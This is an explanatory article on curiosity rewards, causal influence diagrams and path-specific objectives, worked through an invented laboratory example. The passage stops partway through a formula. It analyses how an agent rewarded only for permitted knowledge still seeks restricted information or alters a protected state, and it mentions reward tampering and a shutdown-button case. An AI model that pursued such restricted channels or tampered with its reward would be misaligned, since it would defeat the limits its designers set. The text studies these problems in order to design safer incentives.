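# Path-specific objectives that remove the reward for learning through restricted variables

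## Curiosity rewards, causal diagrams and a small laboratory example

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The reward usually measures success at a task, but it can also measure learning, so that the agent is rewarded for finding things out regardless of how useful the findings later prove. A reward for learning is called an intrinsic reward, or curiosity reward.

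An agent with a curiosity reward investigates whatever earns reward, which may include things its designers don't want it to investigate. For example, they might want a laboratory agent to find out whether a tissue sample responds to a drug without finding out who gave the sample. A permitted variable is one that the agent is meant to learn about and earns reward for learning about. A restricted variable is one the designers have declared the agent should not earn reward for learning about or through. Most of the difficulty comes from "or through", because knowing a restricted variable can help the agent learn a permitted one. One possible remedy is a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that travel along chosen causal paths. Understanding how it works takes some information theory and causal modelling, and an example with two hidden bits is enough to illustrate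 both.

### Why designers pay for information

Task rewards are often rare. An agent that has to find a key, carry it to a door and open a box on the other side may act for a very long time before it earns its first point, and until then the reward gives it no direction. The usual remedy, as Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, is to add a bonus at each step:

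total reward = task reward + η × intrinsic reward

Here η is a weight that designers can shrink as training goes on. Different bonuses reward errors in the agent's predictions, visits to rarely seen states, "empowerment" (how much the agent's actions can influence what it observes next) or information gain.

A bonus that never fades changes the problem the agent is solving, so the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) that maximises the sum of the task reward and the bonus may do badly at the task. Caron and colleagues therefore look for bonuses that shrink to zero once the agent has learned how its surroundings work.

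Some training runs use only an intrinsic reward. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, let agents explore without a task in order to train a world model, a learned predictor of what the environment will do next. The intrinsic reward then controls which experiences the agent gathers, and through them what the world model learns. This makes the reward an obvious place to intervene to keep an agent from learning something.

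### Entropy, mutual information and information gain

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For a single bit that equals 1 with probability p, the formula becomes H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, and a bit whose value is certain has 0.

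Suppose the agent now makes an observation O. The conditional entropy H(X | O) is the uncertainty about X that remains afterwards, averaged over the observations that might turn up. The difference is the mutual information,

I(X; O) = H(X) − H(X | O)

which is never negative and is zero exactly when X and O are independent. Information gain, the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about X after an observation, is this same quantity, calculated with whatever the agent already knows as the starting point. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it in 1956 as a measure of what an experiment provides.

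The word "expected" matters because a single observation can leave an agent less certain than it was. If an agent is 90% sure that a bit equals 1, and a reading with a 10% error rate comes out 0, Bayes' rule lowers its confidence to 50% and its entropy rises from 0.469 bits to 1 bit. The agent has still learned something, and a second measure, Bayesian surprise, captures this by scoring how far its belief moved. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old belief to the new one, Σ new(x) log₂ [new(x)/old(x)], which is 0.737 bits here. Averaged over both possible readings, the fall in entropy and the Bayesian surprise are both 0.211 bits. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) notes that this agreement depends on the agent's starting beliefs matching the true odds.

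Both versions are used as rewards in practice. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) uses the first. Its bonus is proportional to the fall in entropy of the agent's beliefs, including its yes-or-no beliefs about relics, and the bonus's weight declines from one match to the next so that the agent explores early and exploits later.

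The information gained from a sequence of observations equals the sum of the gains from each step, provided that each step's gain is measured relative to everything the earlier steps revealed. Joseph and colleagues build their reward on this chain rule, so an agent that observes the same thing twice is rewarded the second time only for reducing the uncertainty that remained after the first.

### How information gain differs from prediction error and novelty

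The earliest curiosity rewards were for prediction error. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) traces the move from these to rewards for the rate at which that error falls ("learning progress"), and then to rewards for expected information gain. Each change was an attempt to stop rewarding noise.

Elmoznino and colleagues give the exact relation. Let the prediction error be the surprisal of an observation, −log₂ of the probability that the agent assigned to it. On average,

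expected surprisal = information gain + irreducible noise

where the last term is the entropy the observation would still have if the agent knew everything about how the environment works. The noise term does not shrink with experience. An agent in front of a screen that flickers at random between black and white, with even odds the agent already knows, collects 1 bit of surprisal per frame for ever and an information gain of zero. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, and it shows up in experiments. Joseph and colleagues added random distractors to three grid-world tasks, and the success rates of exploration methods without an ensemble of predictors fell to nearly zero. Their own method and an older one, both of which reward disagreement among several trained predictors, went on succeeding. Disagreement is a stand-in for information gain: well-trained predictors differ about what they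 have yet to learn and agree about the odds of a coin.

A novelty bonus is larger the fewer times the agent has encountered a state or observation, so a new pattern of static is as novel as a new fact. However, Caron and colleagues point to earlier work that interprets certain count-based bonuses as the information gain of an agent with one particular statistical model of its observations. Outside such special cases, novelty bonuses and information gain can rank actions differently.

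Information gain is harder to compute than other curiosity rewards because it requires explicit beliefs about the unknowns and a Bayesian update of those beliefs, which large neural networks do not readily provide. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward built from finitely many of a sequence model's prediction probabilities can match information gain in every environment of a broad class. In experimental design, a test's outcome depends on the chosen test and the hidden facts, but not on how earlier actions changed the world. For this setting, they show that suitable rewards converge to the true information gain as the number of observations grows.

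### What these rewards select, and one system that uses them

An agent that perfectly maximises an intrinsic reward may still learn less than it could. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows this for count-based, prediction-error, empowerment and information-gain rewards in a single environment. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action permanently selects either inspection or play. Inspection immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. In play, the display stays on and responds to button presses with digits and colours, following a random rule that the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes. An inspecting agent could therefore reproduce everything a playing agent sees by tossing coins to imitate the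 display. A playing agent could not reproduce the inspection result, because after any finite silence it cannot tell a late alarm from no alarm.

Three of the rewards favour play. The count bonus favours it at horizons of 64 steps or more, because the live display keeps producing a wider variety of labels. The prediction-error rewards favour it however patient the agent is, and so does empowerment, because the display responds to the buttons.

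Information gain fails more mildly. The agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about when, if ever, the alarm will ring, and over an endless run every policy collects those 2 bits on average, so inspection and play tie on the undiscounted total. Any finite horizon or discounting of later rewards breaks the tie in favour of inspection. Viteri and colleagues analyse exact optima in synthetic environments, so their result shows which behaviour the rewards favour but not what a trained agent would do. They also prove that when only finitely many worlds are possible, and the agent gives each of them some probability, total information gain increases with every strict improvement in exploration. That guarantee applies to information about which world is the actual one and doesn't cover a reward for information about one selected variable.

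Belief-based rewards already steer some automated science. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The system takes a dataset with no research question attached, proposes hypotheses, then writes and runs code to test them. It uses Bayesian surprise to direct the search. It repeatedly asks a language model whether a hypothesis is true, first without the test results and then with them, and turns the two sets of answers into probability distributions. The surprise is the divergence between these distributions. A hypothesis scores only if the average belief also crosses 0.5, and a tree search directs more tests to branches that have scored before. Across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses each, the system found 5 to 29% more of these surprises than rival search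 methods. Human annotators with graduate training in science or engineering also found 67% of them surprising.

Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) announced a hosted version of the system in February, and by late May researchers had used it to generate more than 46,000 hypotheses. In one run on breast-cancer data, the probability the system assigned to TP53 mutations being unusually rare among patients with PIK3CA mutations rose from 0.50 to 0.82.

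The size of such a reward depends heavily on which belief counts as the starting point. AutoDiscovery starts every hypothesis from the language model's original belief, even when the system's earlier results have already revealed the answer. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, had experts check supposedly surprising hypotheses and found that earlier findings already bore on 13 of 44 in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) notes that the score measures a change in a model's belief, which need not change how anyone understands the phenomenon.

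### Causal models, interventions and potential responses

Entropy and mutual information describe how variables go together. They are silent on what would happen if somebody changed one of them, and an objective that credits some routes of influence and ignores others needs exactly that. The standard tool is the structural causal model, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define by four ingredients:

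- exogenous variables, the random inputs that come from outside the model;
- endogenous variables, the ones the model explains;
- a function for each endogenous variable, which computes its value from its parents (the variables that directly influence it) and its own random input;
- a probability distribution over the random inputs.

The model can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each parent to its child, and the graph must contain no loops. Only the inputs are random, and once their values are set, the functions determine everything else.

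*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic that makes a good first model. The random input is patients' age, rescaled to be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Physicians give treatment 1 to everyone below 0.8 and treatment 0 to the oldest fifth. Patients on treatment 0 recover if their age is below 0.4, and patients on treatment 1 recover if it is below 0.4 minus a penalty, here set to 0.1. In the clinic's records, 37.5% of patients on treatment 1 recover, and none on treatment 0 do. Treatment 0 is actually better, but it looks useless because physicians give it only to patients too old to recover on either treatment.

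An intervention shows this. The operation do(X = x) replaces the function that normally sets X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. The physicians' habits then no longer affect who gets treated. Under do(treatment = 0), 40% of all patients recover, compared with 30% under do(treatment = 1).

A variable's potential response is the value it takes under an intervention. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a recommender system, in which the posts on display, D, affect a user's opinion, O, and both affect the number of clicks, U. They write O_d for the opinion the user would hold under do(D = d), with the random inputs unchanged. Potential responses can also be nested. U_{O_d} is the number of clicks there would be if the posts stayed at their default but the opinion took the value it would have had under d, so d affects the clicks only through opinion.

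As an example with invented numbers, let D be 0 for apolitical posts, the default, and 1 for political ones. Let opinion be O = D and clicks be U = 2 + D + 3O. There are 2 clicks by default and 6 under do(D = 1). For the nested response, D stays at 0 in the click formula while O is 1, which gives 2 + 0 + 3 = 5. Three of the four extra clicks therefore come through the change in opinion. Nobody can observe the nested response directly, because no real user sees apolitical posts while holding the opinion that political posts would have produced, but a structural causal model still assigns it a value.

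### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram represents an agent's choices in a causal graph by dividing the nodes into three types: ordinary variables, decisions and utilities. Unlike the other nodes, a decision node has no function that sets its value until the agent adopts a policy. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent can observe when it chooses. A utility node holds the quantity the agent maximises and has no arrows out.

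Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, use the example of a Mr Jones who must decide whether to water his lawn. The weather affects both the forecast and the grass, the sprinkler affects the grass, and the greenness of the grass is his utility. He can see the forecast and whether the newspaper has arrived. The diagram shows that the forecast is worth consulting, because it carries information about the weather and therefore the grass, but that the newspaper's arrival is not worth checking. It also shows that he can influence the grass but not the weather, since a directed path runs from the sprinkler to the grass and none runs from the sprinkler to the weather. Directed paths from a decision to a utility also reveal instrumental control incentives. A variable has such an incentive if the decision can change the utility by influencing that variable.

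### The laboratory example

The following example is invented, and its figures are calculated directly from the definitions above. Two facts about a tissue sample are unknown. The permitted variable S is 1 if the sample responds to a drug and 0 if it does not. The restricted variable F indicates which of two donors the sample came from. S and F are independent, and each is equally likely to take either of its two values.

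The procedure ends with a fixed assay that reads Y = S XOR F, which is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match. The same result therefore means opposite things for the two donors. Before the assay, the agent picks one of three actions. WAIT collects no data, TEST measures S directly but is wrong with probability 0.2, and PROBE reads F without error.

The agent's reward depends on its beliefs, so the diagram needs belief nodes, each representing the agent's belief about a fact rather than the fact itself. K_F is the probability the agent assigns to F = 1 after it acts but before the assay. K_S is the probability it assigns to S = 1 after the assay result is available.

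| Node | What it stands for | What sets its value |
|---|---|---|
| S | permitted fact | fair coin |
| F | restricted fact | fair coin, independent of S |
| A | the agent's decision | WAIT, TEST or PROBE |
| M | direct measurement of S | under TEST, S with error 0.2; otherwise blank |
| K_F | belief about F before the assay | under PROBE, the true value of F; otherwise 1/2 |
| Y | assay result | S XOR F |
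| K_S | belief about S after the assay | Bayes' rule, from M, K_F and Y |
| U | reward, in bits | 1 − H(K_S) |

The reward is the agent's initial uncertainty about S, which is 1 bit, minus its final uncertainty about S. The average reward is the information gain about S. The reward has no term for knowledge of F. Arrows run from A to M and K_F, and from M, K_F and Y to K_S. Only K_S has an arrow to the reward. No arrow runs from A to S or F, because the agent's action can change its beliefs about who gave the sample and how the sample responds, but not those facts themselves.

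WAIT earns no reward. With K_F at 1/2, the assay is equally likely to read 0 or 1 whatever the value of S, so the result gives no information about S and the agent's odds on S stay even.

Under TEST, K_F is again 1/2 and the assay again adds nothing about S, so everything rests on the measurement. If it reads 1, Bayes' rule gives

K_S = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and if it reads 0, the same calculation gives 0.2. The remaining uncertainty is the same in both cases: H(0.2) = 0.2 × log₂ 5 + 0.8 × log₂ 1.25 = 0.722 bits. The information gain about S from TEST alone is therefore

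1 − H(0.2) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits

A measurement that is correct 80% of the time thus removes only slightly more than a quarter of the agent's uncertainty. When read, PROBE provides a full bit of information about F and none about S, because the two facts are independent. The reading becomes informative about S only when the assay result arrives.

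## Why an agent paid only for permitted knowledge still seeks restricted knowledge

Leaving the donor out of the laboratory agent's reward does not stop the agent from finding out who gave the sample. The agent needs F to interpret the assay, so it earns the most reward by reading F, whether or not knowledge of F counts towards that reward.

### Two rewards, the same best action

Suppose the designers reward information gain about S and F together. The pair starts with 2 bits of entropy. Under WAIT, the agent sees only the assay result, which shows whether the two facts match. That rules out two of the four equally likely combinations, a gain of 1 bit. Under TEST, the agent also measures S directly, which adds 0.278 bits. Under PROBE, the agent reads F and then works out S from the assay result, so it gains the full 2 bits.

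Now the designers remove F from the reward and count only the information gained about S. WAIT earns nothing and TEST earns 0.278 bits, as before. After PROBE, the agent knows that S equals the assay result if F is 0 and is the opposite if F is 1. Either way, it is certain of S and earns 1 bit.

| Action | Gain about S and F (bits) | Gain about S alone (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| WAIT | 1 | 0 |
| TEST | 1.278 | 0.278 |
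| PROBE | 2 | 1 |

Deleting F from the reward lowers the value of every action by exactly 1 bit, so PROBE stays 0.722 bits ahead of TEST in both columns. By the chain rule, the joint gain is the gain about S plus the gain about F for someone who already knows S. That second term is 1 bit whatever the agent does, because anyone who knows S can always read F off the assay result. Knowledge of F is rewarded in its own right under the joint reward, but once F is deleted it matters only as a means of learning S.

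An agent has to look ahead to see the advantage of PROBE. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts agents that value information only instrumentally, through planning, with agents that value it directly, one step ahead. Before the assay result arrives, PROBE has earned the agent nothing towards S, while TEST has earned it 0.278 bits. An agent that maximised only its next reward would therefore choose TEST and finish with about a quarter of the permitted knowledge it could have had.

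The agent's choice also depends on the assay's error rate. If the assay misreads with probability q, PROBE yields 1 − H(q) bits about S, which is more than TEST yields only while q is below 0.2. At an error rate of 0.3, PROBE yields 0.119 bits and the agent prefers TEST. Leaving F out of the reward is enough when the permitted route is the better one, but designers can't count on that.

*Bayesian Design of Experiments in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (2025) notes that nuisance parameters, the unknowns that affect an experiment but are not its subject, may indirectly inform knowledge of the quantity under study. In *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments*, Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu (2026) trained a neural network to set the rate of a simulated drug infusion over 24 hours, with hourly readings of the drug's concentration. The training objective counted only information about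 how fast the drug is absorbed, not how fast a patient clears it. The trained policy still adapted to clearance, because the most informative schedule for studying absorption depends on it. After the same opening dose for everyone, the policy resumed dosing earlier in patients who cleared the drug quickly and later in those who cleared it slowly.

This is weaker evidence than the laboratory calculation. The policy used what it had learned about clearance, but nothing shows that it chose the opening dose in order to learn this, since an experiment on absorption needs an opening dose anyway.

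*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) argues that a reward function that simply ignores a "delicate" variable is not enough, because instrumental incentives emerge when that variable interacts with the rest of the environment. Delicate variables, such as a user's political beliefs, are those for which designers struggle to specify a reward and which deliberate influence can easily harm. In the laboratory, S and F interact in the assay.

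### Instrumental control incentives

Everitt and colleagues define the instrumental control incentive exactly in *Agent Incentives*, using a nested potential response. Let U be the total utility and pa the observations the agent has when it decides. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*,

E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa]

for some alternative decision d. The right-hand side is the expected utility of acting optimally. On the left, the agent still acts optimally, but X takes the value it would have had under d. Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, suggest picturing two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the utility, there is an incentive on X.

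In the laboratory, with only S rewarded, the optimal action is PROBE, and its expected utility is 1 bit. Suppose the agent still chooses PROBE, but K_F, its belief about the donor, is set to 1/2, the value it would have had under WAIT. The agent can then no longer interpret the assay, and its reward falls to 0. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on K_F.

The graph alone is often enough to tell whether such an incentive is possible. Theorem 18 of *Agent Incentives* states that a single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. A diagram shows only which variables influence which, so models with different functions and probabilities can share the same diagram. The diagram admits an incentive if at least one of those models has it, even if others don't.

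The proof has two halves. If no path runs from the decision through X to the utility, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the utility, so replacing X with X_d changes nothing in any model. If there is such a path, we can build a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The best decision is then 1, which gives a utility of 1. Giving X the value it would have had under decision 0 lowers the utility to 0.

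Without a path there is therefore no incentive, but a path shows only that an incentive could exist. For example, a path runs from A through the direct measurement M and K_S to U, so the diagram allows an incentive on M, but the laboratory model has none. PROBE and the assay already reveal S, so adding TEST's measurement leaves the reward at 1 bit. If the assay were wrong 10% of the time, the same measurement would raise PROBE's reward from 0.531 to 0.636 bits, and the model would have an incentive on M.

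An incentive on a variable also differs from an intention to change it. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) test for intention by asking whether the agent would still prefer its action if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurer were going to pay anyway, so he intends the payment and not the damage to the car. Likewise, if the laboratory agent were certain to learn F whatever it did, WAIT would earn 1 bit, as much as PROBE, so learning F is the agent's reason for choosing PROBE rather than a side effect.

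Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive, but a particular model can have one without the other. When the assay's error rate is 0.3, the agent chooses TEST and does not intend to learn F, but there is still an incentive on K_F because knowing F as well would raise TEST's reward from 0.278 to 0.355 bits.

### The fact and the belief about it

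Theorem 18 gives a misleadingly reassuring result when applied to F itself. No arrow runs from A to F, so no directed path runs from the decision through F to the reward. The diagram therefore admits no instrumental control incentive on F, even though the agent's best action is to read it. The relevant path runs from A through K_F and K_S to U.

Designers therefore need to restrict the belief node. A path-specific objective that avoids F has no paths to exclude, so the agent keeps probing for full reward.

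*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) also separates the true state of the environment from an agent's picture of it. One example is Neptune, whose position astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. The paper represents the telescope as an extra arrow into Galle's decision node, because looking changed what he could base a decision on but did not change Neptune. Adding an arrow changes the diagram, however. The laboratory agent decides for itself whether to look, so its learning has to be represented inside the diagram, which is why the laboratory example needs belief nodes.

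*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used belief nodes earlier, in diagrams where the reward is a function of the agent's belief state. This design follows a 2012 proposal by Bill Hibbard and is meant to remove the benefit an agent could get from feeding false observations to its reward function. The paper leaves the subject of this section, instrumental goals that arise from intrinsic objectives, to future work. It also warns that the reward function must interpret belief states accurately, since an agent could otherwise exploit the errors.

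That requirement is hard to meet in a large neural network, which has no labelled place for its belief about the donor. Friedl and colleagues caution that AI systems may not have interpretable beliefs. Designers may have to restrict something easier to locate, such as a memory entry or the data record that holds PROBE's reading. They then have to account for every route the information can take. If the agent saves the reading to a file and later uses the file to interpret the assay, a path runs from the decision through the file to K_S without passing through K_F.

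### When the agent can also change the fact

Some restricted variables are physical states that an agent can both observe and alter. For example, a trading agent can look up or change the market price of an asset, which is one of the delicate variables that Farquhar and colleagues list.

In a variant of the laboratory example, also invented, F indicates whether the sample is frozen (0) or thawed (1), with even odds. The assay reads S perfectly from a thawed sample and returns no result from a frozen one. The designers restrict F because thawing spoils the sample for other laboratories. The agent can WAIT, PROBE by reading a thermometer, or WARM the sample, which always thaws it. The agent earns reward only for knowledge of S.

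WAIT earns half a bit on average, since half the samples give a result. PROBE earns the same half bit, because the assay itself will show whether the sample was frozen. WARM earns 1 bit and is the best action.

This time a directed path runs from A to U through the fact F, then Y and K_S. If the agent chooses WARM but F takes the value it would have had under WAIT, the reward falls from 1 bit to half a bit, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the state of the sample. Giving K_F its value under WAIT doesn't change the reward, because a result from a thawed sample needs no interpreting. If designers restricted only the belief, the agent would still earn its full reward for thawing samples. Where an agent can gain both by reading a state and by altering it, designers have to restrict both the state and the belief about it.

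### Value of information, value of control and response incentives

*Agent Incentives* sets the instrumental control incentive beside three related concepts. A variable has value of information if the agent could earn more by observing it before deciding. It has value of control if the agent could earn more by choosing how the variable is set. A response incentive exists if every optimal policy changes its decision in reaction to some change in the variable. The original laboratory diagram, with the donor as F, gives these answers:

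| Concept | Does the diagram admit it for the fact F? | For the belief K_F? |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Yes | Undefined, since K_F comes after the decision |
| Value of control | Yes | Yes |
| Response incentive | No | No |
| Instrumental control incentive | No | Yes |

The response incentive is absent because the agent observes nothing before it acts. Everitt and colleagues illustrate response incentives with a university that predicts applicants' grades from their high school. In their diagram, race affects which school an applicant attended, and the school affects the grade. The best predictions respond to the school and therefore, indirectly, to race. Race has no value of information because the school already provides all the information race could give about the grade. If the school is hidden from the predictor, the predictions no longer respond to race, but race gains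 value of information because it would help predict the grade. The drug-dosing policy responded to clearance in a similar indirect way, through the concentration readings.

Value of information comes closest to the everyday idea of wanting to know something. Without PROBE, the laboratory agent can earn at most 0.278 bits. If somebody told it F in advance, and K_F reflected this, it could earn 1 bit, so being told F would be worth 0.722 bits. With PROBE available, being told F is worth nothing, because the agent can find out F for itself. Value of information therefore measures the benefit of being told something, not whether the agent will try to find it out.

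It can also apply to things the agent cannot get. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, note that a pilot would count as having an incentive to observe the altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair, and that controlling whether its opponent resigns at once would have value for a chess program. They introduced control and response incentives to narrow the analysis to what an agent can do. The instrumental control incentive on K_F is therefore the right concept for describing how an agent seeks F, because the agent can change its belief and doing so raises the reward.

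Value of information is still a useful warning, because diagrams leave things out. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) points out that an agent may find a way to observe a variable that the model treats as hidden, like a poker player who peeks at an opponent's cards. If designers drew the laboratory diagram without PROBE, the diagram would admit no instrumental control incentive on K_F. But F would still have value of information, which would give the designers a reason to look for other ways the agent might identify the donor.

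These criteria all assume a single decision, but an exploring agent makes many. Everitt and colleagues describe two workarounds. One is to hold the other decisions fixed. The other is to treat the whole policy as one decision, which hides where an incentive arises. Two papers deal with multiple decisions directly, for value of information. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) covers agents that remember their important past observations. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) proves part of a criterion for agents that may forget them.

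The single-decision criterion can also miss an incentive when another part of the system adapts. In actor-critic training, the actor chooses actions to get good scores from the critic, which learns to predict the actual reward. The working group notes that the actor behaves as if it were trying to control its surroundings, although it does not meet the single-decision definition. A missing path is reliable evidence that there is no incentive only if nothing else in the system adjusts to the change under study.

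## The path-specific objective, defined and computed for information gain

The laboratory agent earns a full bit about S from PROBE because the reading of F affects the reward through K_F. A path-specific objective leaves PROBE available but scores it using the belief about F that the agent would have held after a default action. Farquhar and colleagues present their version as a generalisation of a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah.

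### Ignoring an effect through one channel

Taylor and Olah wanted an agent to choose an action A that maximises the utility U(C) of some outcome C, while ignoring the action's effects through a channel B. In their first example, C is the reward signal an AI receives and B is the source code that computes the reward. An agent that ignores effects through B gains nothing by rewriting the code.

Their formula draws the action twice. Let d and d′ be probability distributions over actions:

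v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], with A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)) and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B))

The draw A affects only the channel, and A′ affects everything else. A distribution d is optimal if no alternative d′ gives a higher v_d than d itself, so the agent cannot do better than d when the channel is held fixed as d would produce it. At least one such distribution always exists, though it may have to randomise over actions.

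For example, suppose an agent outputs 0 or 1, an opponent sees the output and copies it, and the agent earns 1 if the two outputs differ and 0 otherwise. If the agent favoured 1, the channel would favour 1 as well, so the formula would give outputting 0 a higher score. The only stable policy is to choose 0 and 1 with equal probability. The formula scores this policy 0.5, although the agent always earns 0.

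Armstrong (2016), in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, keeps the two distributions but fixes the one that determines the channel. Call the distribution that the agent optimises R and the fixed one R′. The agent then maximises an expression that Armstrong's follow-up, *games for factoring out variables* (2016), lets us write as

Σ R(a) R′(a′) Σ P(B = b | A = a′) E[U | B = b, A = a]

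where the first sum runs over pairs of actions and the second over values of the channel. R′ can put all its weight on a single default action. The agent no longer has to find a distribution that is optimal against itself, only the best action given the channel that the default would produce. If the default in the copying game is 0, the agent outputs 1 and scores 1, while still earning 0 in reality.

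The gap between the score and the real result can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong's follow-up adds a third output to the copying game. If the opponent copies the agent's output, the agent loses 1 for the third output and W for either of the original two, where W can be any large number. An ordinary agent chooses the third output and loses 1. The methods that ignore the channel all choose one of the original outputs and lose W, because they evaluate that output against a channel it would not produce.

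Armstrong's expression has another weakness, which a comment on the original note pointed out three years later. It conditions on B instead of intervening on it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a shutdown button stays unpressed 90% of the time under the default. The agent buys a ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a prize worth 100, and arranges for the button to be pressed if the ticket loses. If the button is unpressed, the ticket must have won, so the expression values this plan at 0.9 × 100 = 90, although its real value is 0.1. Under do(B = unpressed), the ticket still wins only once in a thousand times, so the plan is worth 0.1. For the laboratory agent, conditioning would be undefined, because PROBE always moves K_F to 0 or 1 and the probability of K_F being 1/2 afterwards is therefore zero. An intervention can still set K_F to 1/2.

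Taylor and Olah's formula intervenes on B but draws its value from a separate run of the world. Suppose the agent sees a coin toss and makes either a paperclip or a staple, and then somebody presses a button if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth 2 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 1 if it isn't, and anything else is worth 0. The agent should make paperclips on heads and staples on tails, for an average of 1.5. In the formula, however, the button follows a different toss from the one the agent saw. Following the coin then scores 0.75 and always making paperclips scores 1, so the agent ignores useful evidence about a button it cannot affect. To avoid this, the default run and the scored run have to share their random inputs, as potential responses in a structural causal model do.

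### Pearl's path-specific effect

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) starts from a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. A manufacturer thinking of removing the side effect wants to know how well the drug would work if each patient took as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Giving every patient the same dose would not measure this, because patients also take aspirin for headaches the drug didn't cause.

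Let x be treatment, x* no treatment, Z the amount of aspirin and Y recovery. For a patient with random inputs u, the natural direct effect is

Y_{x, Z_{x*}(u)}(u) − Y_{x*}(u)

The first term is a nested potential response, the outcome if the patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when given the drug, and the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect for this patient is zero, even though the drug would have a direct effect if a doctor also prescribed aspirin.

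Pearl's general definition covers any chosen set of paths. We first choose an edge-subgraph g, which is a selection of arrows from the causal graph. Each variable's inputs then fall into two groups, those that arrive along arrows in g and those that arrive along the other arrows. Inputs along the kept arrows take the values that follow from the new action x. Inputs along the cut arrows take the values they would have had under the reference action x*, with the same random inputs u. In symbols, Pearl replaces each function f_i with

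f_i*(pa_i, u; g) = f_i(pa_i(g), pa_i*(ḡ), u)

where pa_i(g) stands for the kept inputs and pa_i*(ḡ) for the reference values of the cut ones. The path-specific effect is the total effect of changing x* to x in this modified model.

Pearl demonstrates the method on a model where X affects Z and W, Z affects W and Y, and W affects Y. To isolate the path X → Z → W → Y, he gives the function for W the new value of Z but the reference value of X, and gives the function for Y the resulting value of W but the reference value of Z. He can't hold Z or W constant throughout, because both must change for the effect to travel along the path.

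As an invented example, let Z = X, W = Z + 2X and Y = 5Z + W, and compare X = 1 with a reference of X = 0. The total effect on Y is 8, since Z becomes 1 and W becomes 3. Along the path X → Z → W → Y alone, Z is 1, W is 1 + 2 × 0 = 1, and Y is 5 × 0 + 1 = 1, so this path carries 1 of the 8 units. Cutting an arrow removes only the action's effect along that arrow. The variable at the far end still receives an input that varies with everything else that affects it.

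### From an effect to an objective

A path-specific effect measures what an action did along certain paths. Farquhar and colleagues turn it into something for an agent to maximise. Their setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting in steps, with its state at each step divided into a delicate part Z and a robust part S. Actions and both parts of the state can affect the next values of both parts, and rewards can depend on either. (This S is a general label for the robust state and not the laboratory's permitted bit.)

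Definition 5.1 in their paper has three ingredients besides the model: an edge-subgraph G′, a default action ā and a policy π for the agent's future actions. The path-specific objective for an action a, given random inputs ε, is

U^{G′,ā}_{π,a}(ε) = SE_{G′}(a, ā; U, ε)

where SE_{G′} is Pearl's path-specific effect along G′ and U is the total utility. We calculate it in the model in which the agent follows π after the current step.

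Their Proposition 1 gives a simpler form for the subgraph that protects the delicate state. Apart from a term for the utility under the default, which is the same for every candidate action and so cannot alter their ranking, the objective equals

U_{π, Z_ā, a}(ε)

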